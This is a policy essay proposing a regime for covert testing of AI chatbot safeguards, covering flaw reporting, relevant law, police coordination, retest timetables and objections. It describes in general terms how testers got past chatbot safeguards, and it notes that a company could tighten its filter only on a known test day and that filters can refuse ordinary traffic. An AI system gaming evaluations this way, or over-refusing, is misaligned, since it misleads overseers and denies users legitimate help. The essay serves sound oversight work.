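Testers also need somewhere to send what they find. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues called in 2025 for better reporting of AI flaws by outsiders. For their follow-up, *FLARE-AI* (2026), they compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. They found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

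Their own system has six required fields and can send one report to several developers and public databases. It stops reports that involve child abuse images and directs the sender to the proper authorities. Several organisations have agreed to connect to it, but no one has yet measured its effect on how quickly companies fix flaws.

### What current law permits

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, directly or through independent experts, and demand access to it, including its source code. But the Commission must send the company a request stating its reasons and a deadline, so the company knows about the evaluation in advance.

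An older EU regulation on market surveillance comes closer to permitting covert tests. It lets authorities obtain product samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act extends it to AI systems. An official could plausibly rely on this power to open a chatbot account under a false name. However, the power exists to check legal compliance, and the Act's main duties on catastrophic misuse apply to the underlying model rather than the chatbot. We found no public example of authorities using this power on a chatbot.

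The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also describes a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says they can claim an exemption if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't appoint a suitable evaluator. Since the company appoints the evaluator, it knows about the test.

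The events of September suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel a company to hand over a model. American federal testing of unreleased models is also voluntary, and it is secretive. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism that they reveal very little about how they test.

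California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law that December. Neither law set up covert testing by the state. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most of the industry's risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legally required.

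None of these rules explicitly provides for unannounced tests of a chatbot's safeguards. GAO was able to test without such a rule because anyone can sign up for a public chatbot. New legislation would help most by protecting testers and requiring companies to act on the results.

### Before and during the test

The TSA warns local police before its covert tests, but this is not enough in a test of AI, because the company could report the invented attacker to police anywhere in the country.

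The tester could give a list of the test accounts to a national police unit that can be reached day and night. When a company reports a threat, the unit would check the list before sending officers. The company would not know about the list, so the test could still measure whether it called the police and how quickly. Once the unit had recorded the call, the tester could tell the company that the account was a test, which would end the emergency. The list wouldn't help if the company called a local force that didn't know about the unit, so every persona also needs an address and phone number that the tester controls. A persona should never use a real person's identity.

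The list of test accounts could leak, as news of airport tests often did, so the police unit should be able to look up a single account without seeing the product names, scenarios or dates. Nobody at the company, including its lawyers and senior managers, needs advance notice of the tests.

Testers should stop as soon as an answer meets the agreed definition of a miss, because more detail adds danger without changing the result. They should encrypt the transcripts, store them on computers that are not connected to the internet, and record who opens them. Graders must not paste the transcripts into an ordinary AI tool, which would send the dangerous text to another company. After the retest, the auditor can destroy the working copies and keep a sealed one in case of a dispute.

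### Repair, retesting and publication

Telling one company about a fault immediately would protect the public sooner, but it could alert the others to the test. The tester should therefore test all the products within a few weeks, then inform every company on the same day. If a fault would let almost anyone get help with a mass-casualty attack, the tester should tell the company immediately, even if that spoils the rest of the test.

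The company needs enough information to find the fault. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. The tester should also provide the transcripts and times. With this information, Anthropic could have checked GAO's finding, which it said it could not verify. The tester should also retire the accounts used in the test.

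TSA left weaknesses unfixed for years, partly because no step had a deadline. AI companies could follow the timetable below. Its 90-day period is common practice in security research, and the other periods are suggestions.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Every company receives its results, and faults common to several products go to all the developers affected |
| 2 | Each company names the person responsible for the repair |
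| 14 | Temporary protection is in place for the most serious faults |
| 90 | Repairs are due |
| A secret date between 91 and 150 | The auditor retests without notice |
| 180 | The auditor publishes the results, whether or not the company has repaired the faults |

The date of the retest has to be secret because a company that knew the date could tighten its filter for that day. Like the first test, the retest needs both harmful requests and harmless ones that closely resemble them.

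Ninety days may be too long if a company can update its filter overnight, and too short if it has to retrain a model. The regulator could allow extra time for a repair, but nobody should be able to postpone publication indefinitely, as the withheld airport findings show. The published report should give the products, versions, dates, number of tests, both error rates and the outcome of the retest, but not the prompts, transcripts or techniques.

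A regulator could also reward companies for finding faults before covert testers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes regimes that reduce or waive penalties for an organisation that discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. These regimes can exclude serious or bad-faith cases. A company would then have less to fear from a covert test that found a fault it had already reported.

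### Naming the companies

GAO was right not to name the companies after testing each only once. But anonymity does little to keep attackers from finding the weakest product, because they can try all four in an afternoon. It also harms customers and careful companies, because if one product fails badly and the report names none, all four come under suspicion.

If the sample is large enough to estimate a failure rate for each product, the auditor could keep the companies' names secret until the retest and then publish them. The report would include both the failure and the repair for any company that fixed its product in time. If the sample is too small, the auditor should give each company its own results and publish only the combined figure.

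### The objections

**Covert tests take reviewers' time away from real threats.** The hypothetical plan described earlier includes 60 harmful tests of each product. If each test produced 50 flagged requests, reviewers would have 3,000 extra requests to handle per product. Over a month, that would add 2% to the workload at the hypothetical company with 5,000 flagged requests a day, which seems bearable.

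The effect on the police could be much larger. OpenAI recently made about 200 referrals to law enforcement in a quarter. If a company with that many referrals also reported all 60 test accounts in one quarter, its total would rise by about 30%. The police list would prevent most of the wasted investigations, but reviewers would still have to prepare the referrals. Testers should therefore spread the most alarming scenarios over the year.

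**Offenders could learn from the publicity.** Someone who gave up after one refusal might try again after reading that ordinary techniques worked on all four chatbots GAO tested, even with the details redacted. Publishing after the repair reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a repair rarely stops every method. The companies could measure the effect by comparing how many requests about attacks they blocked in the weeks before and after GAO's report came out on 18 November. Until they publish those figures, this objection remains unanswered.

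**Companies will block too much.** A company that gets bad publicity for every miss and none for its false alarms has a reason to tighten its filter. A filter can become so strict that it refuses nearly half of ordinary traffic, as Anthropic's bug-bounty prototype did. Customers want looser filters, and Anthropic did loosen Fable 5's biology filter, but a small group such as toxicologists may not have enough influence to get a filter changed. Reporting false alarms alongside misses would help, although journalists may still quote only the misses.

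Cooperative testing generally finds deeper faults than covert testing. Anthropic gave American government scientists unreleased models and documentation of known vulnerabilities, and Rozen and Godoy report that the scientists found ways around its safeguards, which the company then patched. A covert tester who gets a refusal often can't tell whether it came from the model, a separate filter or the website. If the budget is fixed and the company is willing to cooperate, most of the money should go to cooperative testing.

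A smaller covert programme is still worth having, because cooperative testing doesn't show whether the public product has the settings the researchers examined, or how the company treats a customer it doesn't recognise. Cooperative testing also ends when the company or a government withdraws its consent. If covert tests made companies less willing to cooperate, the public could lose more than it gained. There is no good evidence on how likely this is, which is another reason for a body other than the safety institute to run the covert tests.

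### The Senate hearings

Senator Hassan, who requested GAO's test, will become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027. One of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety, Mascaro reports.

A committee can obtain more information than individual lawmakers because it can compel witnesses to testify and companies to produce documents. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about security lapses. Both companies replied, but neither gave all the information requested, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

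The senators could ask each company which of GAO's findings it has reproduced, what it changed as a result and whether it will promise not to sue good-faith testers. Congress could also check the companies' claims of improvement by asking GAO to repeat the test on their current products, this time with enough attempts to estimate how often each product fails.
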